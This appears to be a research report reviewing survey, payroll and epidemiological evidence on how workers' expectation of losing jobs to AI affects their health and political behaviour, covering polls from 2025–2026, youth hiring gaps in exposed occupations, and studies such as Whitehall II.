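# Expecting to Lose Work to AI: Effects on Health and Politics

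## Expecting to lose a job and losing one

Many workers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take their jobs or other people's within a few years. A worker who expects to lose a job may sleep badly, put off buying a house, look for other work or vote for a different party, even in a year when the employer dismisses nobody. Psychologists and epidemiologists have studied workers under threat of redundancy since the 1970s. Economists and political scientists have studied regions that lost factories to imports or robots. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have also run surveys and experiments about AI. These studies mostly cover people who are afraid but still employed, so the older research is the best guide to what such fear does over years.

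People who expect to lose a job often do lose it later, so a researcher who studies them afterwards sees the effects of both the expectation and the loss. This problem arises throughout this research, and separating the two effects requires some defined terms.

### The states a worker passes through

Imagine that Irene, aged 44, has settled motor-insurance claims at the same company for eleven years. She may never have heard of her occupation's exposure to AI, which is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers estimate this share from a list of the occupation's tasks to find out which jobs AI could change. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses two measures of exposure. The first consists of ratings of individual tasks that Eloundou and colleagues produced in 2024 with the language model GPT-4. The second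 is based on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do, and separates requests that hand a task over from requests for help with it.

Even if claims handling scores high on both, Irene may not lose her job. If software lets each handler settle twice as many claims, the company may need half as many handlers, or it may cut its prices, sell more policies and need as many as before. The outcome depends on how many more policies customers buy at the lower price.

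Irene answers a survey question about the chance that software will take over her work in the next ten years. Her answer, 40%, is her perceived automation risk. This is a personal estimate, so a colleague with the same tasks and the same exposure to automation may answer 5%.

Job insecurity is a worker's own sense that their present job is at risk, whatever the real risk. The perceived threat can have any cause, such as a merger, a bad year or software, but the term covers only the job that Irene has now. Cognitive job insecurity is how likely she thinks she is to lose that job, and affective job insecurity is how much she worries about losing it. The two can differ. A colleague two years from retirement may think redundancy quite likely and rather look forward to the payment, while another with a large mortgage may think it improbable and still lie awake worrying. A questionnaire that asks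 only how likely job loss is will not measure the second colleague's worry.

In January Irene hears that the company is testing a system that drafts settlements, and she begins to expect to lose her job. In March a letter confirms that her post will close on 30 June. Throughout these months she is experiencing anticipated job loss, which means that she is still employed but expects to lose her job because of notice, a rumour or a forecast. Some psychologists, such as Probst and Jiang (2016) in *Mitigating Physiological Responses to Layoff Threat*, reserve the term for people with formal notice, because notice removes the doubt and lets the worker start to plan, although the threat remains. Irene may well feel different in March than in January, and the difference matters for AI because most people who fear losing work to it have heard a forecast or a rumour but have not received notice.

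On 30 June she loses the job. This is displacement, an actual job loss caused by a change in the employer's need for labour. If the company had dismissed her for fraud, she would have lost her job but not been displaced. She is now unemployed unless she finds other work at once.

Expecting to lose a job and losing it don't always go together. The company may withdraw the letter. Irene may resign in April for a safer job because of the threat of displacement, and the records will show only a resignation. Some workers lose a job without worrying beforehand, and others worry for ten years but keep the job until they retire. This last group is the most useful to researchers because displacement played no part in any effects the worry had on them.

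### Whose job people fear for

Irene's answers also depend on whose job the question is about. She may fear for her own job, or for her household, including her husband's work and the prospects of a daughter who is about to leave university. She may also think her own job is safe but fear for jobs in the country as a whole. Surveys often do not distinguish between these fears. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), a paper from the French Treasury, cites a survey in which 62% of French people think that AI puts jobs at risk. That figure describes a view about jobs in general and does not show how many of the 62% expect to lose their own.

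Worry about one's own job is more likely to lead to high blood pressure or a job search, while worry about the country can change how people vote without affecting their sleep. Fear for one's children falls somewhere between the two. Surveys cover it least, which is unfortunate because the employment evidence of 2026 is more relevant to the children than to their parents.

### What AI had done to employment by late 2026

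The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in these firms rose by about 6%, and in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI it rose by about 4%.

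Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The more exposed occupations therefore employed 19% fewer young workers than they would have if employment there had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, while the number who left or lost their jobs changed little. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright. Where AI mostly assists the worker, employment held steady or grew. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

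These findings do not settle whether AI is the cause, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call them descriptive. Some of the divergence between exposed and unexposed occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they control for the education an occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP firms than in national surveys. A shorter companion piece, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of statistical model. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so high rates are a poor explanation, and neither remote work nor interest rates would be expected to produce the pattern by age. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, reports a similar decline in government records. In the industries and states most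 exposed to AI, employment of early-career workers fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again chiefly because employers hired fewer of them.

The findings in France are similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (a Banque de France post, October 2026) that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (Journal du Net, 2026) reports that, among 21- to 29-year-olds, these hires fell 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, and that the gap narrows with age. Yet contract terminations also fell, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Workers who already have jobs may even be slightly safer than before.

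The dispute is sharpest in Canada. A Statistics Canada study of November 2026 found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring, as MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics (November 2026), in "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline", so Canada lacks the gap between more and less exposed jobs seen in the United States. Earlier in the year, two of the agency's researchers, Mehdi and Frenette, found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment generally grew up to December 2025 whatever an occupation's exposure. They could not say whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population growth or trade tensions with the United States.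 The Bank of Canada found a higher risk of unemployment in highly exposed jobs since 2019, because unemployed people in those occupations took longer to find work. The rate at which workers lost or left their jobs stayed roughly equal in more and less exposed occupations.

Nobody can yet put a figure on the total effect because, according to DG Trésor, too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of AI. But in the American and French studies and the Bank of Canada's, the damage, if AI is doing any, shows up in hiring. On this evidence, Irene has little reason to expect a redundancy letter this year. She has more reason to fear what would follow one, since she would be looking for work in an occupation that is taking on fewer people, and more still to worry about her daughter's first job. So some of the fear now rests on real events, though often not on the event people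 say they fear. Before 2022, researchers could treat fear of AI as almost pure expectation, but now some people in their samples have sent off two hundred applications without an answer.

### Why worried people differ from others before the worry starts

If a survey finds worse health among workers who fear for their jobs, the fear may have made them ill, but there are other possible explanations. One is reverse causation, in which poor health causes the fear. A man with a bad back who took thirty days of sick leave last year has good reason to think he will be dismissed first. Temperament can produce the same pattern without either causing the other, because a pessimistic person will give gloomy answers about both job and health in the same questionnaire. A bad workplace can also produce it, if a failing firm both overworks its staff and is about to dismiss them.

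A similar problem arises in politics. Voters who already support a party that talks constantly about vanishing jobs may have picked up the fear from the party. If so, a correlation between job fears and votes for that party would not show whether fear wins votes. Researchers have four main ways around these problems, but each leaves some questions unanswered.

One way to separate the effects of worry from those of a pessimistic temperament is to follow the same person over time. If Irene answers the same questions every year, a researcher can compare her answers in a worried year with those in a calm one, which removes the effect of lifelong pessimism because it is present in both. Probst and Jiang describe a study by Burgard and colleagues that tracked workers for three to ten years and found worse self-rated health among the persistently insecure, even after accounting for earlier health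 and actual job loss. This method cannot remove the effect of anything that changes at the same time as the worry. If Irene falls ill in May and starts to fear for her job in June, a yearly survey will record both together and won't show which came first.

Warnings that come from outside, such as an announced closure, help researchers estimate the effect of expecting to lose a job. Researchers compare workers who receive a warning with similar workers who do not, measuring both groups before and after, as in a well-known study of British civil servants. Suppose the threatened group averaged 4 days of sickness a year before the warning and 7 after it, while the other group went from 4 to 5. The threatened group rose by 3 days and the other by 1, so the estimated effect of the warning is 2 days. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It assumes that sickness in the threatened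 group would also have risen by 1 day without the warning. Employers do not choose which departments to close at random, however, and if the threatened department was already declining, with its staff growing more tired each year, the 2 days include some of that decline. Once the closures happen, the comparison also includes the effect of losing the job, unless the researchers stop measuring before then.

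Sometimes there is no warning to study, so researchers look for an outside event that raised the threat for reasons unconnected with the workers themselves. Economists call this an instrument. The best-known example is the China shock, the rapid rise in imports from China from the 1990s, which cut manufacturing jobs in some regions far more than in others. Towns that made furniture in 1990 were hit much harder than towns that made cement, for reasons that had little to do with how pessimistic their residents were. Suppose that in the harder-hit towns 10 more workers in every 100 fear for their jobs, and 2 more in every 100 vote against the government. Dividing 2 by 10 gives one extra protest vote for every five extra frightened workers. This estimate is correct only if imports affected votes solely through fear, but they plainly affected votes in other ways too, by closing plants, holding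 down wages and emptying high streets. An instrument of this sort can therefore provide good evidence that an economic blow caused a political change, but much weaker evidence that expecting the blow did.

The cleanest method is to assign the threat at random. Researchers cannot hand out real redundancy letters this way, so they vary what people are told. In an information experiment, randomly chosen people receive a fact or an estimate, such as the share of jobs like theirs that machines could do, and researchers compare their views with those of people who received nothing. In a framing experiment, randomly chosen groups read different accounts of the same matter. Because assignment is random, ill health, temperament or party loyalty can explain a difference between the groups only if chance distributed those traits unevenly.

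In Probst and Jiang's pilot study, 60 American undergraduates read about Kris Buford, an imaginary 45-year-old manager at a food company with three children, a mortgage and almost no savings, and tried to put themselves in his place. A randomly chosen half then read an urgent memo announcing his redundancy, while the others read one about a flu outbreak. The two groups did not differ significantly in age, gender, employment or past experience of redundancy, so the memo was the only systematic difference between them. In the main experiment, 84 students read a layoff notice while sensors recorded their heart rate and the electrical response of their skin, a sign of stress. Afterwards some wrote for five minutes about their feelings and others about their plans for a job search, and the skin response fell further in those who wrote about their feelings. Because the students were reacting to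 someone else's job loss in a single sitting, it is unclear how far the results apply to a claims handler who has spent eighteen months reading about AI, and a larger sample of students would not settle that.

The report's review of the evidence on AI starts with how many people share Irene's expectation and how often such fears come true. It then covers how the threat of job loss affects people's health and behaviour, compared with the effects of factory closures. After that, it covers the political effects, from votes, demands on government and trust in democracy to regulation and organised resistance to AI.

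## How many people expect AI to take jobs, and how often such fears come true

In June 2026, 53% of Americans told pollsters they worried that someone in their household could lose a job to AI. In the same month, 6% of employed Americans said that AI would replace their own job, and 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. The pollsters asked about different people's jobs and different periods, and some asked about worry while others asked for a prediction.

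### Six questions about AI and jobs

The 53% comes from a poll of 4,531 adults that the research company Ipsos ran for the news agency Reuters and completed on 9 June. According to Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*, 37% were not worried at all and 10% were unsure or gave no answer. Worry differed little by age, sex or education, but 61% of Democrats were worried, compared with 47% of Republicans.

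Two days later Ipsos began another poll, for the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative. In Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), 1,309 employed people each picked one of five statements about their own job. Only 6% picked "AI will replace my job". Another 34% expected AI to improve their job by helping with some tasks, 24% expected it to make the job harder or less satisfying without replacing them, and 34% expected no effect. The 6% figure compares with 53% in Ipsos' other poll from the same fortnight.

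Between 22 and 28 June, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults what AI would do to the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Of these, 71% expected fewer jobs and 5% expected more (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

Since 2017, Gallup has asked workers whether they personally worry that technology will make their job obsolete in the near future. The question does not mention AI. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% now have this worry, up seven points in a year. In a February 2026 poll, which Sanders (2026) covered for the Associated Press, Gallup asked employees how likely AI or automation was to eliminate their job within five years. According to SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work*, 18% thought this likely. In most waves of Gallup's panel since 2023, only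 3% to 4% called it very likely.

In December 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, a regional arm of the US central bank, asked workers to rate the statement "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Just over 10% chose 4 or 5, according to *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026).

| What people were asked about | Who answered | Share | Source |
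|---|---|---|---|
| Worry that AI could put a job in the household at risk | US adults, June 2026 | 53% | Europe Sun |
| Worry that technology could make their own job obsolete in the near future | US workers, August 2026 | 27% | Saad |
| Likely loss of their own job to AI or automation within five years | US employees, February 2026 | 18% | SAN |
| Worry about losing their own job due to AI, 4 or 5 out of 5 | US workers, December 2025 | 10% | Bracha and colleagues |
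| "AI will replace my job" | Employed Americans, June 2026 | 6% | Ipsos |
| Fewer jobs in the US over 20 years | US adults, June 2026 | 71% | McClain and Park |

### Why the answers differ

Irene's colleague with the large mortgage worries about being laid off, though it seems improbable. The colleague would probably tell Gallup about the worry but would not pick "AI will replace my job" in the other poll, because that option is a firm prediction. The two polls would then correctly record the same person as afraid in one and unafraid in the other.

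Two figures from Gallup's August poll support this. Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a Russian news agency's account of the poll, reports that only 24% worried about a layoff, against the 27% who worried that technology would make their job obsolete. A job that becomes obsolete normally ends in a layoff, so if people were estimating probabilities, the layoff figure should be at least as high. Some workers probably take "obsolete" to mean that their skills will lose value, which can frighten people who don't expect to be laid off.

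The household question raises the figure in a different way, by counting more people. If 27% of workers worry about their own job, and the worries of two working partners are independent, the chance that at least one of them is worried is 1 − 0.73 × 0.73, or 47%. With a working adult child in the household, it is 61%. In practice these numbers are lower, because couples often share a trade or a gloomy outlook and many households have one earner or none. Still, the larger count could account for much of the gap between 27% and 53%, even if individual workers are no more worried.

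The period a question covers matters for similar reasons. A worker who faces a 3% risk of losing their job each year has a 14% chance of losing it within five years, 26% within ten and 46% within twenty. People with the same view of the yearly risk will therefore give far gloomier answers about the next 20 years than about next year. Pew's question covers two decades and is about the whole country, so "fewer jobs" would be correct even if employment fell only slightly.

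Bracha and colleagues found that 60% of workers expected AI to bring layoffs or a smaller workforce to their industry, six times the share who feared for their own job. In trade, manufacturing and transport, 65% expected cuts in their industry and 3% feared for their own job. This gap could be wishful thinking, but the two expectations can both be right. If an industry cuts one job in twenty, everyone in it can correctly predict layoffs while 95% correctly expect to stay.

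### What has changed since 2017

Poll results depend heavily on wording, so changes in the answers to one unchanged question are better evidence. In Gallup's series, the share of workers worried about obsolescence stayed between 13% and 17% from 2017 to 2021. It reached 22% in 2023, was 20% in 2025 and is now 27%. The samples are small. The 2023 poll included 491 workers, according to The Columbian, so its figure could be off by about four points either way through chance alone. The seven-point rise in the past year is a little more than chance would usually produce, and the doubling since 2017 is much more.

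Which workers worry most has also changed. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* shows that worry among college graduates rose from 8% to 20% between 2021 and 2023, while among workers without a degree it stayed at about 24%. By August 2026 graduates were more worried than non-graduates, at 29% to 25%, according to *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a report on the poll by the Malaysian broadcaster Astro Awani. The gap between age groups was wider, with 34% of those aged 18 to 44 worried and 19% of those aged 45 or over, according to Sputnik.

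Other pollsters also found increases. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. The Boston Fed's figure doubled from 5% to 10% in a year. None of the workers with doctorates in its 2024 sample feared losing their job to AI, and 14% did a year later, but the survey covers only about 1,300 household heads, so few of them can have doctorates.

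Americans have become more pessimistic about technology and the country, but they are no more worried than usual about losing their own jobs in the next year. Every month the New York Fed, another regional arm of the central bank, asks people for the percentage chance that they will lose their job in the next twelve months. The average answer in August 2026 was 13.8%. This is an average of probabilities, not the share of workers who expect to lose their job. CEIC's *United States Survey of Consumer Expectations*, a data company's record of the same series, puts the average from 2013 to 2025 at 13.4%, with a low of 10.8% in February 2022 and a high of 20.9% in April 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. In August 2026 people also put the chance that national unemployment would be higher in a year at 44.4%, the most since April 2020.

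### Where the expectation comes from

Few people fear AI because they lost a job to it. Revell (2026), in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, reported Gallup data in which only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the reason, while more named restructuring or the elimination of their role. The true share could be higher, since some employers may have restructured because of AI without saying so. But it would have to be many times higher for personal experience to explain why more than a quarter of workers worry about this.

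Some of the fear comes from forecasts, including some of the starkest, made by the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. According to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026), such forecasts and alarming headlines are "clearly influencing the bad vibes", but people lose their jobs to AI far less often than the public thinks.

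People also hear about layoffs that employers link to AI. In May 2026 the software company Intuit announced that it would cut 17% of its staff, partly to concentrate on AI. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that the company had cut its customer service staff "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000". Axios' *AI job anxiety* quotes him and reports that a month earlier he had described plans to hire thousands of salespeople. Salesforce sells AI software for customer service, so Benioff had a commercial reason to advertise the cut, and the hiring plan got less attention.

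Other people's experiences add to these fears. Europe Sun quotes Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey who recently lost a job writing letters to government officials and suspects that AI played a role. People who hear her story will probably remember it as a job lost to AI, whether or not AI was the cause.

Workers' fears also depend on what they see at their own workplace. SAN reports that 23% of employees whose employer has adopted AI think they will probably lose their job within five years, against 18% of all employees. In Gallup's panel, frequent users of AI worry more than others. The Boston Fed's results show that worry does not depend on use alone. After adjusting for income, industry, age, education and other characteristics, Bracha and colleagues found that about 6% of workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive feared for their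 job, as did about 6% of those who strongly disagreed. Among workers who neither agreed nor disagreed, the share was 21%. This group was also the most likely to report new and unmanageable demands at work. Bracha and colleagues suggest that these workers are using AI for some tasks without getting much out of it, and feel they are falling behind.

None of these comparisons shows that stories cause fear, because anxious people may also read more frightening news. *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* (2026) reports an experiment that avoids this problem by randomly assigning some of its 314 participants to read narratives in which AI acts on its own and humans lose control of it. These readers became more anxious about losing their job to AI. The size of the effect depended on how useful people thought AI was, but not on how easy they found it to use. The effect remained when the researchers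 allowed for people's general opinion of themselves and their abilities. In a second study of 1,189 people, which did not use random assignment, those who saw AI as having more control over humans were also more anxious about their jobs.

The experiment shows that a story can raise people's fear of losing work to AI even when nothing about their jobs has changed. It does not show that the fear is mistaken, because people also learn of real dangers from stories. The experiment tested only a single reading, so it does not show whether the anxiety lasts until the following week or what effect hundreds of headlines over several years would have.

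### How often workers are right about losing their job

Economists were comparing workers' expectations of job loss with what happened to them long before ChatGPT. They can check whether people who reported a higher risk lost their jobs more often, and whether the average estimate matches the share who lost their jobs. Workers' answers can be accurate in one of these ways but not the other. Suppose the hundred people in a department put their risk at 15% on average, and three lose their jobs within the year. They overestimated the risk fivefold. But if all three had answered 40% or more, the answers would still have been quite useful for identifying who was in danger.

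The Health and Retirement Study has followed thousands of Americans aged over 50 since 1992, and its interviewers ask those in work for the chance, from 0 to 100, that they will lose their job in the next year. In *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, Melvin Stephens (2004) found that workers who gave higher numbers lost their jobs more often, even after he allowed for their measured characteristics. Nathaniel Hendren (2017) used the same survey in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* and found that the average answer was about 16%, while about 3% of the workers lost their job in the following year.

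Hendren also showed that the knowledge workers revealed in those answers is enough to explain why companies do not sell private insurance against redundancy. If an insurer set its price to cover a 3% risk, workers who knew their department was in trouble would buy the policy and workers who felt safe would not, so perhaps 8 in 100 customers would claim. If it then raised the price to cover an 8% risk, the safer customers would leave and the share claiming would rise again. Hendren calculated that no price would make such a policy profitable. Workers who learned they were likely to lose their job also cut their spending before it happened.

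Part of the overestimate probably comes from the way people use percentages. Somebody who has no idea may say 50%, and few people say 2%. If 80 of 100 workers say 5% and the other 20 say 50%, the average is 14%, almost exactly the New York Fed's figure, even though most of the workers think their jobs are fairly safe.

The overestimate may also be smaller for the workforce as a whole than Hendren's figures suggest, since older workers who have been in a job for years seldom lose it. American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1% of their employees in a typical month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or about 12% a year. That figure includes dismissals for misconduct and counts people twice if they lose two jobs in a year, so the share of workers who lose a job in a given year must be lower.

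Workers are also slow to notice when the risk changes. In *Perceived Unemployment Risks over Business Cycles*, Du, Monninger and colleagues (2025) estimated how Americans would have answered the New York Fed's questions as far back as 1978. Compared with machine-learning forecasts that used only information available at the time, these expectations lagged behind the real risk and varied widely between people. A commentary in Newsday makes a similar point about the University of Michigan's consumer survey, which asks about the chance of losing a job in the next five years. The average answer is a poor forecast because it has tended to peak around the time that employment starts to recover. The recent rise in pessimism doesn't fit that pattern, because it follows several good years for workers. They may have noticed something that earlier respondents could not, or they may be reacting to the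 headlines.

Workers know more about themselves than about which firms are likely to lay people off. Lehner, Talesara and Wickard (2025), in *Worker Beliefs about Layoff Risk*, studied unemployed people in Austria, where layoff rates differ a lot between firms and tend to stay different. The job seekers understood that a firm's past layoffs predict its future ones, and they preferred firms with fewer layoffs, but they were often wrong about which firms those were. Horwich (2026), in *To identify true sources of employment and income risk, ask workers*, describes research based on workers' own expectations. It found that what happens to workers depends mostly on their skills and how well they fit their job, and that shocks such as changing technology matter less than economists had thought.

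This limits how far the older studies apply to AI. Irene knows that her manager dislikes her and that new policies are down this quarter. Such knowledge is probably why workers' answers about the next year are informative, but it gives her no special insight into what software will do by 2031. Stephens and Hendren tested expectations about losing a job for any reason in the near future, not fears that AI will take one's job within five or ten years. The workers surveyed by the economists Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh put their risk of losing their job to automation at 35% on average, and there is no comparable record to check that number against.

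### An earlier forecast of mass automation

Experts have made this kind of long-range forecast before. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*. With machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by whether computers could take them over. They then trained a statistical model on nine features of each occupation, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion it requires, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 American occupations, including 98% for insurance claims clerks. They classed occupations with a probability above 70% as high-risk. These made up 47% of American employment, and Frey and Osborne thought that computers might be able to do these jobs within "a decade or two".

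Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do, and said they were not predicting how many jobs would disappear. Much of the press left this out and reported that robots would take almost half of all jobs. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn redid the estimate for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using what individual workers said they did at work. People with the same job title often do different things, and many people in "automatable" occupations spend part of the day on work that machines did badly. Arntz and colleagues put the share of automatable jobs at 9%.

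US payrolls grew from about 136 million people in 2013 to more than 158 million in 2025. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez (2021) studied 21 countries in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, an OECD paper. Between 2012 and 2019, employment rose by 18% in low-risk occupations but only 6% in high-risk ones. The ranking of occupations by risk was therefore somewhat useful, but anyone who expected half of all jobs to vanish was badly wrong. Workers' own expectations are likewise somewhat useful for identifying which jobs are more at risk, but they overstate how many will be lost.

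Frey and Osborne's two-decade forecast runs until 2033, but its ranking of occupations is already dated. They gave application software developers a 4% chance of automation because they thought originality would protect them. Software development is now among the occupations most exposed to AI, so even a forecast that ranked occupations fairly well in its first years can fail when the technology changes.

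### A noisy signal or an overestimate

On one reading, the fear measured in these polls is an imprecise but useful guide to who is at risk. Workers have been able to tell, to some extent, whose jobs were in danger, and fear has recently risen most where there is most reason for it. Young people and graduates have become much more worried, and American payroll data show employment falling behind among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Kaymak (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young.

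On the other reading, people are overestimating the danger, as they usually do. Average estimates have been well above the actual rate of job loss, the five-year answers in the Michigan survey have been most pessimistic at the wrong time, and only 1% of laid-off workers blame AI. Kaymak's findings also support this reading. As in Canada, unemployment in exposed occupations has risen because people take longer to find work, not because workers are losing their jobs faster.

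The evidence suggests that the average worker's estimate for the next twelve months is too high, though it is still useful to know which workers give the highest estimates. For the next five or ten years, people disagree about whether the effects of AI so far are a good guide to its later effects, and we can't settle that from workers' past accuracy. Gallup's panel could provide a direct test. Its earliest wave dates from 2023, so by 2028 researchers could check which of the workers who thought they would probably lose their job had actually lost it.

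## Health between the first warning and the job loss

Researchers have studied how the threat of job loss affects health in workers who had heard they might lose their jobs but were still working.

### How a threat can harm before anything happens

In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman argued that stress depends on two judgements, which people often make without noticing. In primary appraisal a person judges whether something they value is in danger, and in secondary appraisal whether they have the means to cope. When the danger seems greater than their ability to cope, they feel stress and their body prepares for an emergency, with a faster heartbeat, more stress hormones and lighter sleep. This reaction helps someone jump out of the way of a car, but it can do damage if it continues for months. Both judgements can be about the future, so Irene can be under stress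 as soon as she hears about the software, before it has drafted any settlements.

Leonard Greenhalgh and Zehava Rosenblatt applied a similar idea to jobs in 1984. They proposed that felt job insecurity equals the severity of the threat multiplied by the worker's powerlessness to resist it. Severity covers how much the worker stands to lose and how likely the loss seems. If Irene scores 8 out of 10 for severity and 7 for powerlessness, her insecurity is 56. A colleague who stands to lose just as much but could move to the company's fraud department might score 8 and 1, for an insecurity of 8. Adding the scores would give 15 and 9, making the colleague more than half as insecure as Irene. Multiplying them implies that a worker with a way out feels little insecurity however large the threat. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI probably score high on powerlessness, since someone like Irene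 can work harder than her colleagues but cannot slow down the software.

A worker who loses a job can lose more than pay. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who studied an Austrian village in the early 1930s after its textile mill closed, later argued that a job also gives people a timetable, contact with others outside the family, a shared purpose, social standing and something to do. Griffin (1993), writing for the British Office of Health Economics, also argued that work matters to most people's wellbeing for reasons beyond money. The review *The health and safety effects of job insecurity* attributes the harm of unemployment to lost income, isolation and lower self-esteem.

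A worker under threat still has all these things, so if her health gets worse before the job ends, the cause may be expecting to lose them but cannot be the loss itself.

### The missing measurement in Michigan

In the 1960s Stanislav Kasl and Sidney Cobb followed about 100 men at two Michigan factories that were about to close, along with a comparison group of men in steady jobs. Nurses visited the men at home before the closures and for up to two years afterwards. While they waited for the closures, the men reported more days when they felt less well than usual, but not more symptoms. According to Probst and Jiang, Cobb found in 1974 that men facing the possible loss of their jobs had higher cholesterol and uric acid in their blood and excreted more noradrenaline, a stress hormone.

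The men already knew by the first visit that their factory would close. Kasl and Cobb therefore had no measurements from before the threat, and had to judge the effect of waiting partly by comparison with the men's health after they had settled into new jobs. If a man's new job suited him better than his old one ever had, his health during the wait would look worse than usual even if the wait had done him no harm.

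### A government department up for sale

Researchers can rarely measure workers' health before the first rumour, since nobody knows where the next rumour will start. For *Health effects of anticipation of job change and non-employment*, Ferrie, Shipley and colleagues (1995) had such measurements by luck, because they were already running Whitehall II, a study of 10,308 office staff in 20 London civil service departments. One department was the Property Services Agency, which designed, built and maintained government buildings. The researchers had examined its 666 participants by the end of 1986, when nearly all civil servants still had secure jobs. Early in 1988 the press began to report that the government meant to restructure the agency. By that December the government had decided to privatise it, and in December 1992 it sold the design and construction business.

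In 1989, between the first reports and the sale, 526 of the agency's 666 participants answered a second questionnaire, as did 7,607 of the 9,642 participants in the other 19 departments. Ferrie and colleagues compared the two groups' second answers after adjusting for age, grade and each person's first answer.

| Measure, compared with other departments | Men in the agency (410) | Women in the agency (116) |
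|---|---|---|
| Own rating of health over the past year | Significantly worse | No significant difference |
| Number of symptoms in the past two weeks | Significantly worse | Significantly worse |
| Number of health problems in the past year | Significantly worse | No significant difference |
| Long-standing illness | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Psychological distress | No significant difference | No significant difference |
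| Smoking, drinking and exercise | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The men's health worsened on every measure, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Distress rose more in the agency than elsewhere, by about as much as in other studies of threatened workers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results for women were less consistent, and the study included only 116 women, so it could have missed quite large effects.

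All these measures are self-reported, and workers hoping to retire on medical grounds have a reason to report poor health. But they would be most likely to report a long-standing illness, and reports of long-standing illness did not clearly rise. Threatened staff did not smoke more, drink more or exercise less than other civil servants, so worse habits do not explain their worse health. Stress is the most likely remaining explanation, although the threat also changed the work. The agency had lost 10% of its professional and technical staff in the year to April 1989. In later interviews, employees described scarce information, constant rumour, new working practices and worsening relations with managers and colleagues. Some of the decline in health may therefore have come from a worse workplace rather than from expecting to lose the job.

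The researchers examined the staff again just before the sale, and Ferrie reported the results in a chapter of a 1999 World Health Organization book. Compared with women in other departments, the agency's women had systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) 3.5 points higher than their earlier measurements would have predicted. The men's blood pressure had not risen. Both men and women had gained weight, by an average of about 1.6 kilograms for a woman 1.65 metres tall and about half that for men. They had also divorced or separated more often than other civil servants. Blood pressure rose in some earlier studies of closures, fell in others and stayed the same in the rest, so the rise among the agency's women is weak evidence.

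By then the comparison group was under threat too. The government was turning parts of other departments into executive agencies, which run public services at arm's length from ministers, and many staff knew that privatisation could follow. More than 40% of staff outside the Property Services Agency expected this change or had been through it, which made the Property Services Agency's staff look less badly affected than they were. The researchers also studied these other staff separately. Among men who thought their section might become an executive agency, 24.0% had distress scores high enough to suggest a psychiatric disorder, compared with 17.8% of men with no change planned. These men were also more likely to sleep five hours a night or less. Among women there was almost no difference in distress, though those expecting the change smoked more and were more likely to take no exercise.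 Men's blood pressure was clearly higher only where the change had already happened.

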